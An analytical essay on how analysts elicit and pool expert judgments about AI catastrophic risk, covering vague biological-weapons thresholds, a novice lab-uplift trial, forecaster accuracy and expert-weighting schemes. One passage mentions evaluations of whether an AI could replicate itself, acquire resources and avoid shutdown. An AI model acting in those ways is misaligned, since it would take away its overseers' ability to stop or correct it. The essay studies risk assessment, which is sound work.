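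Experts don't always accept the numbers they see. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test, run while the cyber-risk models were being built, in which an expert reviewer received 12 probability estimates with reasons. Three of the estimates had been deliberately falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was one reviewer, and the estimates concerned attacks without AI, where experts have real cases to draw on. A false estimate of the damage from a future model would be harder to spot.

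The Delphi survey of 272 AI experts didn't test its organisers' claim that Delphi limits conformity. The main text of the paper reports the final ratings but not how they changed from round to round, so it doesn't show whether the experts conformed.

The experts gave final ratings, on a five-point scale, of how vulnerable different groups, such as AI users and developers, were to each risk. The organisers counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% of the experts chose the median answer and at least 90% were within one point of it. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

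Part of that difference arises because "extremely vulnerable" is the top of the scale. It can be the median only if at least half the experts choose it, which is already close to 60%. A median in the middle of the scale doesn't require half the experts to choose the same answer. After all three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

Two features of the survey could also make the movement between rounds misleading. The organisers filled in each expert's previous answers in advance, which saved time but made it easier to leave them unchanged. And 58 of the 272 experts didn't complete all three rounds, so the spread of answers could have changed because of who left. The data are public, so researchers can check this by following the same people through the survey.

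The reasons for a change matter more than its size. The organisers point out that Delphi can remove disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions, and those are worth removing. If expert E on the illustrative panel lowers her estimate from 10% to 1.9% because she had been thinking of all AI models and the question was about one, the analyst should use the new number. If E lowers it only because the other four looked doubtful, the analyst has learned nothing about the risk and should keep using 10%. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs E's private estimates from before and after the discussion and E's reason for changing her mind.

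## Biological thresholds and disagreement about words

Experts who agree on everything an AI model can do may still disagree about whether it has crossed a capability threshold, because thresholds contain words such as "significantly" and "meaningful". Arguing about the facts won't resolve this disagreement. The analyst has to separate it from disagreement about what the model can do before combining the experts' answers.

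### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the policy's fifth version that year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from September 2025. Anterola and colleagues still used those two versions when they compared companies' thresholds in July 2026.

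| Threshold | Who gets help | Compared with | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Design and deploy a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19, without recruiting a world-leading specialist |
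| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | The tools of 2021 | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Not stated | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole production cycle without people |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI (stated for its cyber threshold) | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale |

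OpenAI's High level covers only creating a weapon, while Anthropic's similar-looking threshold for known weapons also covers deploying it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, however, summarises the threshold as helping someone "synthesize a known weapon". An expert who thinks a model is useful in the laboratory but not for releasing a pathogen could therefore say that it meets the threshold as summarised but not as written in Anthropic's policy.

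Estimates of uplift also depend on the baseline. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of making a certain virus with the tools of 2021, 5% with the best AI models of 2023, and 6% with a new model. The new model triples her chances compared with 2021 but raises them by only a fifth compared with 2023. If the question doesn't specify a baseline year, two experts can agree on all three percentages and still disagree about the uplift.

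Comparing each model with the one before it has a different problem. If every new model raises a novice's chances by a fifth, no single release may look significant, but after five releases a 5% chance has become 12%.

Experts asked about a "catastrophic" attack could also reasonably have different scales of harm in mind. Anterola and colleagues report that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses the word in its ordinary sense, and its novel-weapons threshold starts at harm on the scale of COVID-19, which killed millions.

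The companies also measure different things. OpenAI bases its thresholds on what a model lets people do, while Google DeepMind bases its thresholds on how much harm to expect. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level for cyber risk without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

The same can happen in biology. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 10%, and a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. The model gives an attacker the same amount of help however often people try, but it adds 5,000 expected deaths a year if someone tries once a year and five a year if someone tries once in a thousand years.

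### What counts as "significant" help?

Whether a model meets a danger threshold can depend on how a single word is read. When Anthropic released its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, its novel-weapons threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In the card, Anthropic acknowledges that many models already give "significant help" on a literal reading.

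A model can help a team significantly, in the ordinary sense, by saving it a month of reading or by letting it succeed where it would otherwise have failed. Two people could agree completely about what each model can do and still disagree about whether AI has passed the threshold. Someone who counts both kinds of help would say that it did so long ago, while someone who counts only the second might say that no model has reached it.

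A good reason to reject the literal reading is that a threshold most models have passed can't identify the ones that need stronger safeguards. But without the literal reading, the developer has to decide how much help counts as significant, and may do so after seeing the test results for a model it wants to release.

Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May 2026. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic described the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision.

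That description fits the new definition of help, but the required harm also changed, from "far beyond" COVID-19 to comparable or worse. A model that could replace a specialist in making a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would meet only the new wording. The old wording alone might cover a model that couldn't replace a specialist but greatly helped an expert team make something much worse.

The new wording makes it easier to argue from evidence. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold. Three weeks later, it reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, and that these limited its ability to replace experts. A critic can test that claim by looking for tasks on which the model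 does replace experts.

The threshold is still somewhat ambiguous. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes the question as whether models can substitute for expert researchers or "meaningfully accelerate" them. A model that halves a specialist's working time accelerates her work without replacing her. The reviewers also wanted more evidence, including new tests developed with third parties, more tests with human participants, and independent risk assessments. To their knowledge, Anthropic had added no new automated test for this threshold since May.

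Anthropic had the same problem with its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold refers to compressing two years of progress into one, which, as Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page, could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic said it meant the first. In July, it said the threshold is not crossed if progress continues at its usual pace but would have slowed sharply without AI's help.

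Clearer wording doesn't guarantee agreement about risk. Anthropic's own review concluded that its earlier policies had not created a consensus on how risky various models were, especially in biology, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

### Asking questions with factual answers

Someone who knew all the facts could answer a good question without asking what its words mean. Decision analysts call this the clarity test. "Would this model significantly help a novice?" fails the test because that person would still have to ask how much help is significant.

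A better version describes an experiment. Suppose 100 science graduates with no experience of virology each have six months, a fixed budget and a standard laboratory. How many would make a specified harmless virus using the internet and the best AI models of 2023? How many would do it with the new model, with its safeguards switched off? If one expert says 10 and another says 40 in answer to the same question, they disagree about the facts. The question can pass the clarity test and still be useless as a seed question, because the experiment may never happen.

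The analyst can also split the risk into actors, attempts, success rate and harm, much as Righetti did, which can reveal disagreements that a single estimate hides. For example, one expert might expect ten attempts a year and think a model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, while another expects one attempt a year and a rise from 1% to 2%. Both conclude that the model adds one successful attack per century, but they disagree by a factor of ten about the number of attempts and about how likely each is to succeed.

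The order of the questions also matters. If an analyst first asks whether a model has crossed the threshold, an expert who says yes may then choose a number that justifies her answer. She may also know that a yes would delay the release. Asking for the number first makes her less likely to fit it to a label, although an expert who knows the action level can still deliberately choose a number above or below it.

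The analyst can find out what experts mean by a label by asking them all to rate the same invented cases, called vignettes. For example, she could ask whether a model's help is "significant" if it raises the success rate from 5% to 6%, 8%, 10% or 20%. An expert who says no to 8% and yes to 10% has a cut-off between them. Because the vignettes state the facts, differences in the answers come from how the experts use the word.

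It also helps to vary the starting point. An expert who thinks in ratios will find a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 50% to 55%, because the chance doubles, while an expert who thinks in percentage points will find the second rise more significant. Both might call a rise from 5% to 10% significant, so that vignette alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

Gary King and colleagues used this technique to correct a misleading comparison in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their government did. The Chinese respondents rated their own influence more highly, even though Mexico was a democracy. But the two groups also rated the influence of the same fictional citizens differently, and adjusting for this reversed the result. The method works only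 if people apply the same standard to a vignette as to the real question, and an expert with a stake in the verdict might not do so.

Another option is to replace the disputed word with a test result. For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards as soon as a model can complete the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network even once within a fixed computing budget. They argue that a line between zero and non-zero success is harder to dispute than one at a success rate of, say, 5%.

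To avoid relying on a single lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the exact interval they specify, one success always meets that requirement, so it adds no protection. The verdict can therefore depend heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50. However, they want evaluators to fix the number of runs in advance. In biology, they found too little evidence to propose a comparable threshold.

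### Why averaging yes-or-no answers misleads

Suppose an analyst asks three experts whether an AI model gives novices significant help with a step of an attack, and only one says yes. She then asks each expert to estimate how much the model helps, and uses vignettes to find how much help each one counts as significant.

| Expert | Success without the model | Success with it | Calls it significant if the rise is at least | Answer |
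|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 10% | 3 points | Yes |
| Y | 5% | 10% | 8 points | No |
| Z | 5% | 5% | 3 points | No |

X and Y have identical views of the model, and Z disagrees with them about the facts. But Y uses the word "significant" differently from X and Z, so from the answers alone, Y and Z seem to agree and X looks like the outlier.

An expert says yes if the rise she expects is at least as large as her cut-off. If expert i expects a rise of dᵢ and has a cut-off of cᵢ, then

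Share of yes answers = (number of experts with dᵢ ≥ cᵢ) / (number of experts)

The share reflects both beliefs about the model and standards for using a word. It would rise from one-third to two-thirds if Z became convinced that the model helps. It would rise by the same amount if Y adopted X's cut-off, although nobody would have learned anything about the risk.

The difference affects what the analyst should do next. If a trial found that the model raised the success rate from 5% to 10%, Z should change her answer but Y shouldn't. If it found no effect, X should change hers and the panel would agree, though X and Y would still use the word differently. Agreeing on a definition could change Y's answer without a trial, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement between X and Z.

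It is better to combine the estimates and then apply one cut-off. The average expected rise is 3.3 percentage points and the median is 5 points, both of which are significant by X's standard but not by Y's. The verdict therefore depends on whose cut-off the decision maker adopts, which the one-to-two vote obscured.

Asking for probabilities instead of a yes or no doesn't solve this. An expert who says there is a 60% chance that a model has crossed a threshold might be unsure what the model can do, unsure what the threshold means, or both. A company may also treat a threshold as crossed only as a precaution, in which case its yes is not an estimate.

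### Disagreements that survive clear definitions

Better wording doesn't remove every large disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes the adversarial collaboration that followed the 2022 tournament. Its participants all used the same definition of existential catastrophe when they estimated the chance that AI would cause one by 2100. The median was 20% among those concerned about AI, all experts in relevant fields, and 0.12% among the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters.

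The participants worked together to find the cruxes of their disagreement, meaning the questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their views of the longer-term risk. They estimated how likely each answer was and what they would believe if they learned it. A leading crux was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

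Even the best questions accounted for little of the gap. The organisers calculated that one of the strongest would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about 1.

An invented example shows what a question needs in order to do better. Suppose the concerned group thinks a yes has a 50% chance, and would put the risk at 30% after a yes and 10% after a no. The sceptics think a yes has a 10% chance, and would put the risk at 0.3% after a yes and 0.1% after a no. These figures match the two groups' current estimates of 20% and 0.12%. An onlooker who thinks a yes has a 30% chance would expect the gap between the groups to shrink from 19.9 percentage points to 15.8.

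If both groups and the onlooker gave a yes the same chance, the expected gap wouldn't shrink, however strongly the groups reacted to the answer, because each group's current estimate is already the average of what it expects to believe later. For the expected gap to shrink, the groups therefore have to disagree about how likely a yes is, as well as change their estimates in response to the answer. Even then, the gap might not shrink. In the example, a no would halve it to 9.9 points, but a yes would widen it to 29.7.

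The groups were much closer on a broader question, the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years by causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. So the sceptics mainly doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe this century, but they were not confident that it would turn out well.

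The broader question changed both the outcome and the time horizon, so these figures alone don't show which change mattered more. People can also agree on a number more easily when a question covers so many outcomes. One person might give 30% because she fears extinction, and another might give 30% because she fears widespread misery. The analyst should ask about each outcome separately before concluding that they agree.

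The question about METR remains open until 2030 unless an evaluator finds such an AI sooner. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, but the findings Anthropic summarises from that work concern automated AI research, not an AI's ability to survive on its own. Anthropic raised its own assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Without numbers, an outsider can't tell how much the estimated risk rose.

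### When the dispute is about acceptable risk

X and Y might have different cut-offs because one of them misunderstood the question, which is easy to fix. They might also disagree about other facts. If Y thinks stronger safeguards would block a lot of useful medical research and X doesn't, the analyst can ask them how many legitimate requests the safeguards would refuse, then pool their answers.

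But suppose they agree on all of that. Both think that the model would add one expected death a year and that the safeguards would delay research worth $50 million a year, but X would require the safeguards and Y would not. They disagree about how much risk is acceptable in exchange for the research, and better estimates of the risk won't settle that. Averaging their cut-offs would be a compromise between their values and wouldn't make any estimate more accurate.

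Their knowledge of virology also gives neither of them a special right to make that choice, since other people would bear the risk. Anthropic says its risk reports will explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, which at least makes the judgment visible. It also thinks its recommendations for the whole industry would probably work best if third parties decided whether developers' safety arguments were adequate. An outside body would still have to choose an acceptable level of risk, but it would not have a model to sell.

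If a regulator lowered the illustrative panel's action level from 1% to 0.1% a year, the number of experts whose estimates reach it would rise from two to four without any expert changing her estimate. The experts can estimate how likely a catastrophe is at each level of safeguards and what the safeguards would cost, but the regulator must choose the action level and defend that choice.

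## Forecasts of a laboratory trial by three kinds of expert

An experiment can show how many novices would complete a laboratory task, but usually nobody runs one. In 2025, the non-profit Active Site did, and 77 forecasters predicted the result. Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, but this is a fairly weak reason to trust superforecasters more on AI-assisted epidemics.

### What the trial measured

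For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly chose 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

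Four of the 77 AI users succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have more than doubled a novice's chances or cut them by three-quarters. Two more successes among the AI users would have raised the ratio to about 1.2. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

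The trial was too small because its designers expected many more people to succeed. They had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance that AI helped at all at 85.5%. The AI users also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers hadn't planned the combined analysis in advance, and its interval is also consistent with no benefit.

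The trial tests forecasts of each group's success rate better than it tests forecasts of uplift. For the group with four successes among 77 people, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 1% to 13%. For the internet-only group, it is about 2% to 15%. Forecasts of a 30% or 40% success rate were clearly too high, but the trial can barely distinguish a twofold uplift from none.

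### What the forecasters expected

Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The last column below is each row's success rate with AI divided by its rate without AI.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
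| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups.

Superforecasters were much closer than virologists on both success rates. But the virologists' medians imply less uplift than the superforecasters' do, so the ratio between their medians was closer to the actual ratio. This comparison is rough, because the ratio of two medians isn't necessarily what the median forecaster believed. Still, it shows that someone can badly misjudge how hard a task is for novices and be roughly right about how much AI helps them.

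The differences between the groups of forecasters could also be due to chance. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with all the other forecasters and got p-values of 0.065 for forecasts about the trial's AI group and 0.179 for forecasts about its internet-only group. When they compared the superforecasters with the two expert groups combined, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727. None of the four is below the usual cut-off of 0.05. These were t-tests, which compare averages, so a few extreme forecasts could have obscured a real difference between typical forecasters in each group.

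As another check, they repeatedly drew random samples from their forecasters. In more than 75% of the samples, superforecasters had the lowest median forecasts and virologists the highest, so there is a fair chance that a new panel would give a different order. The researchers suggest that forecasting skill may be more useful than subject knowledge for predicting such trials, but warn against drawing firm conclusions from "a single, somewhat noisy result".

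### Do the scores justify different weights?

Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers, using a rule that, much like Cooke's scores, rewarded forecasts that were both accurate and informative. The 15 most accurate respondents were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to profession, the chance of finding no virologists in the top 15 would be only about 1.5%. This is stronger evidence than the t-tests gave that the virologists were less accurate, although the choice of 15 was arbitrary and the pattern stands out only in hindsight.

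The 15 panelists who forecast the trial best gave a median risk of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. These medians differ by a factor of 1.7, while the middle half of the panel's answers spans a factor of 200. The middle half of the top 15's answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70, so an analyst who listened only to them would still face most of the original disagreement.

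The effect on a linear pool is harder to predict. A forecast of 10% adds 0.13 percentage points to the average of 77 people, but 0.67 points to the average of 15. If even one of the top 15 gave a forecast that high, restricting the panel to them could raise the average while lowering the median.

The 12 questions all concerned a single trial, so one mistaken belief could produce several errors, as with benchmark dates. They may therefore not be enough for performance weights, even though Cooke's panels typically had about that many. The success rates were also lower than most people expected, so anyone who habitually gives low probabilities would have scored better. The same habit would produce a low estimate of outbreak risk whether or not the risk is low.

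The trial also covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site gave the participants a fully equipped laboratory and the materials they needed, and they didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. A forecaster could predict their success perfectly without knowing how many people want to cause an epidemic or how many of those the police would stop. The outbreak question also included laboratory accidents, so some of the risk doesn't involve novices.

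The forecasters' answers to another question give a rough idea of how much the trial matters. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models:

| Imagined success rate with AI | Median risk of an outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A simple model nearly reproduces these medians. In it, 0.2 percentage points of the risk have nothing to do with novices' laboratory skills, and every 5% of novices who succeed adds 0.1 points. The risk is then 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2% for success rates of 5%, 25% and 50%. If that is roughly what the forecasters had in mind, only a third of their 0.3% depended on anything the trial measured. Someone excellent at predicting the trial would have no special insight into the other two-thirds.

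### Closer agreement after the result

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 most accurate forecasters. The forecasters cut their estimates of novices' ability to produce a virus much more, which makes sense if they thought most of the risk came from people other than novices.

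The second set of risk estimates also covered a substantially narrower range. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial's result and to the forecasters seeing one another's predictions. The result was new evidence about AI, but other people's predictions may have added only pressure to conform. The researchers could have separated these two effects by showing the forecasters the result first, and one another's answers only after they had revised their own.

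Forecasts of future trials suggest that some of the agreement was excessive. If Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, each success adds 1.3 percentage points, so that range covers a difference of little more than one success. Chance alone would typically shift the result by about three points in either direction, even if every forecaster had estimated the true rate correctly. For a repeat in 2030, the median was 11%, and the middle half ran from 8% to 15%.

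(An individual forecaster may have been much less certain than this, since the range shows only how far the forecasters differed from one another.)

### The forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters had made the opposite mistake about written tests, underestimating how soon AI would do well on them. The panel that put the risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% with stronger AI, also predicted when AI would reach various levels of ability. Williams and colleagues report that most experts expected this to happen between 2030 and 2040. On the virology troubleshooting test, o3 had matched the best of five teams by April 2025, at least five years earlier than most experts and superforecasters had predicted. AI had probably also reached a second of these levels, on long-form questions about biological threats.

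The troubleshooting test has 322 questions, and leading experts who took portions of it averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

If used as seed questions, the benchmark dates would favour people who expected rapid progress, while the trial would favour people who expected novices to struggle. Neither set alone would identify someone who expected both. The two surveys used different panels, so their published medians can't show whether forecasters who did well on one kind of question would also have done well on the other.

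The two expectations are consistent. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the AI users never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because people can copy a technique more easily after watching someone do it.

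Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to reach the benchmarks later than it did, so the superforecasters' better forecasts of the trial don't establish a general skill at predicting AI. The 2022 tournament also gives reason to doubt such a skill, because AI experts did better than superforecasters on its near-term questions about AI.

### Newer models and repeat trials

A ranking of forecasters based on 2025 models may not apply to later models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) report an analysis of the participants' conversations with the AI models, which found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding the novices back. The 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so Rodriguez and colleagues think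 future trials could find more uplift.

If they are right, some of the forecasts that were too high for 2025 may be closer to the truth for 2026. A virologist who expected 40% of the AI users to succeed might have judged novices' manual skill fairly well but overestimated the models' advice. An analyst who gave her forecasts less weight because of the 2025 result would then be penalising her for an error that newer models have partly removed.

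A repeat of the trial could test this, but as of early November 2026 no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a newer benchmark of 100 routine tasks, but it tests how well AI agents interpret experimental data and involves no novices.

In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors recommends running such trials about every six months and recording predictions beforehand. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Even at two trials a year, collecting ten results would take five years, and the models in the earliest trials would be long out of date. The essay also warns that trials might underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because participants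 may be slow to learn how to use it.

### One vote per person or one per group?

An analyst who has no good grounds for weighting individual experts differently still has to decide how much each profession should count. If she weights everyone equally, each profession's influence depends on how many of its members she happened to recruit.

Suppose every superforecaster puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, every biosecurity expert at 0.5% and every virologist at 3%. These estimates are invented, but the first panel below has the same mix of experts as the real one.

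| Panel | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists | 0.90% | 0.40% |
| The same, with 60 superforecasters | 0.67% | 0.27% |
| The same, with 51 virologists | 1.54% | 0.74% |
| One vote per group | 1.20% | 0.53% |

With an action level of 1%, the linear pool would trigger safeguards if the analyst recruited 51 virologists but not if she recruited 17, even though no expert's opinion changes.

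One vote per person makes sense if people's errors are mostly independent, because the average of a larger group is then more reliable. But virologists have similar training and read the same papers, so they probably share many errors that recruiting more virologists wouldn't remove. If the error that a group's members share is as large as each member's individual error, a group of 30 deserves only about 2.5% more weight than an equally skilled group of 17, which is close to one vote per group.

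However, giving each group one vote makes the answer depend on how the analyst defines the groups. If she treats the biosecurity experts and virologists as a single group of biologists, their average is 1.40%. Averaging that with the superforecasters' 0.1% gives 0.75%, so the developer no longer needs the safeguards. The analyst should choose the groups before seeing the estimates, publish each group's estimate separately, and tell the decision maker if regrouping changes the verdict.

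### Giving each group the part it knows

Another option is to split the risk into steps and ask each group only about the steps it understands. Machine learning researchers could predict what the next models will be able to do, biosecurity specialists could estimate how many people will attempt an attack, and superforecasters could supply base rates. Righetti's reviewers, by contrast, each estimated every step.

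Here is an invented example. Machine learning researchers give a 40% chance that next year's models will offer reliable laboratory advice. Biosecurity specialists expect one attempt by novices every two years, and think an attempt has a 2% chance of causing an epidemic with reliable advice and 0.2% without it. The yearly risk from novices is

0.5 × (0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 0.2%) = 0.46%

If superforecasters put the risk from all other human causes at 0.2%, the total is about 0.66%. It would rise to 1.02% if the machine learning researchers had said 80% instead of 40%. The verdict therefore depends on the researchers' forecast of AI progress, and the analyst can concentrate on that question.

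The steps aren't independent, though, because more people might try if models were better. If reliable advice doubled the number of attempts, the original total would rise from 0.66% to 1.06%. The biosecurity specialists would have to estimate the number of attempts separately for each level of AI ability, so they would need to know what the machine learning researchers meant by "reliable".

It is also hard to know which group understands which step. Virologists' forecasts of how many novices could complete the laboratory tasks were the furthest from the trial's result, even though virologists would seem the obvious people to ask. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn. The trial's designers also overestimated the success rates, despite having consulted experts and run pilot tests.

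The other assignments have a little more support. The question about the internet-only group concerned a base rate, and superforecasters' median forecast of 8% was close to the actual 6.6%. The panel whose forecast for the virology test was too slow consisted of biologists, biosecurity experts and generalists, so its mistake doesn't count against asking machine learning researchers about AI progress. But no comparable result shows whether biosecurity specialists are good at estimating the number of attackers.

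An analyst could rely mainly on each group for the steps it knows best and still ask the other groups for their estimates. If superforecasters then estimate that 8% of novices would succeed without AI and virologists estimate 30%, she can ask both groups for their reasons before multiplying either figure by the estimates for other steps.

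## Weighting experts without known answers

An analyst who can't test her experts could weight them by traits such as reputation, the consistency of their answers, or skill at predicting one another's opinions. Researchers have tried all of these methods on questions whose answers they could check. Some methods beat equal weights, but mostly under conditions that a panel on AI hazards wouldn't meet.

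### Reputation and self-ratings

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) ran six workshops for 123 people working in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. After brief introductions, the participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and each other to do on a test. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their field, discussed their answers and answered again.

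The participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was 0.85, and it was high even in workshops where most people knew each other only from a one-minute introduction. In all six workshops, people with more years of experience got higher ratings.

Colleagues' ratings of an expert were a poor guide to her accuracy. Across the six workshops, the correlation between an expert's rating and the accuracy of her final answers ranged from −0.12 to 0.47, and none was statistically significant. But the workshops were small, and a handful of questions measures accuracy only roughly. Combining all six gives a correlation of about 0.18, just short of significance, so reputation may predict accuracy slightly.

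Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average was generally at least as accurate as its most highly regarded member. This comparison favours the group, because the average was taken from answers given after discussion, while the individual's answers were given before it.

Other credentials were little better at predicting performance in a study of 76 people who made estimates about the Great Barrier Reef. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports no clear differences in performance by age, nationality, academic title or type of employer. There was some evidence that the 54 people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't. An analyst might therefore consider publication when deciding whom to invite, but couldn't use it to rank a panel on which everyone has published.

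Self-ratings could easily decide the outcome on the illustrative panel. Suppose experts A to D each rate themselves 7 out of 10, E gives a 2 out of modesty, and the analyst weights their estimates in proportion to these ratings. The linear pool falls from 2.28% to just under 1%, and the developer can go ahead without stronger safeguards. If E gives a 10 instead, the pool is 2.89%.

The workshop participants rated themselves slightly lower than their colleagues rated them, but these ratings didn't determine anyone's weight. Experts might rate themselves higher if they knew that a high rating would give them more influence. They could also give high ratings to colleagues who share their views, or to the only people on the panel they had heard of. On a panel that mixes virologists with machine learning researchers, many experts would have little basis for rating each other.

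### Citations

Citation counts are harder to manipulate at short notice. In *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang tried them on seven panels from a European and American study of nuclear accidents. They weighted each expert by how many papers by other panel members cited her. They excluded self-citations because these usually outnumbered citations from other members.

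Here are the calibration scores of the two pools, where a score below 0.05 counts as a failure:

| Panel | Citation weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 0.002 | 0.092 |
| Internal radiation dose | 0.071 | 0.113 |
| Soil and plants | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 |
| Farm animals | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Wet deposition | 0.125 | 0.003 |
| Dry deposition | 0.399 | 0.002 |
| Atmospheric dispersion | 0.355 | 0.259 |

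Citation weights turned two failures into passes and one pass into a failure. On the early health panel, the most cited experts tended to perform worst. If we multiply calibration by information, as Cooke's method does, citation weights score higher on five of the seven panels (the paper reports four), although both pools did very poorly on one of the five, soil and plants. Performance weights scored higher than both on all seven, but they were tested on the same questions used to set them.

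Leaving out the experts whom nobody else on the panel had cited didn't reliably help either. In tests on four panels, this lowered the equally weighted pool's calibration score on two, raised it on one and didn't change it on the other.

These results are a bit better than I expected, but they come from only seven panels, and the nuclear experts belonged to established fields with long publication records. On an AI panel, weighting by citations would favour senior virologists over security researchers who rarely publish. It would also give little weight to company staff whose work on dangerous capabilities is confidential, even though they may know the models best.

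### Experts who contradict themselves

An expert's probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For example, the chances that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 100%. An analyst can check coherence without knowing whether the event will happen, and could give less weight to experts whose probabilities are incoherent.

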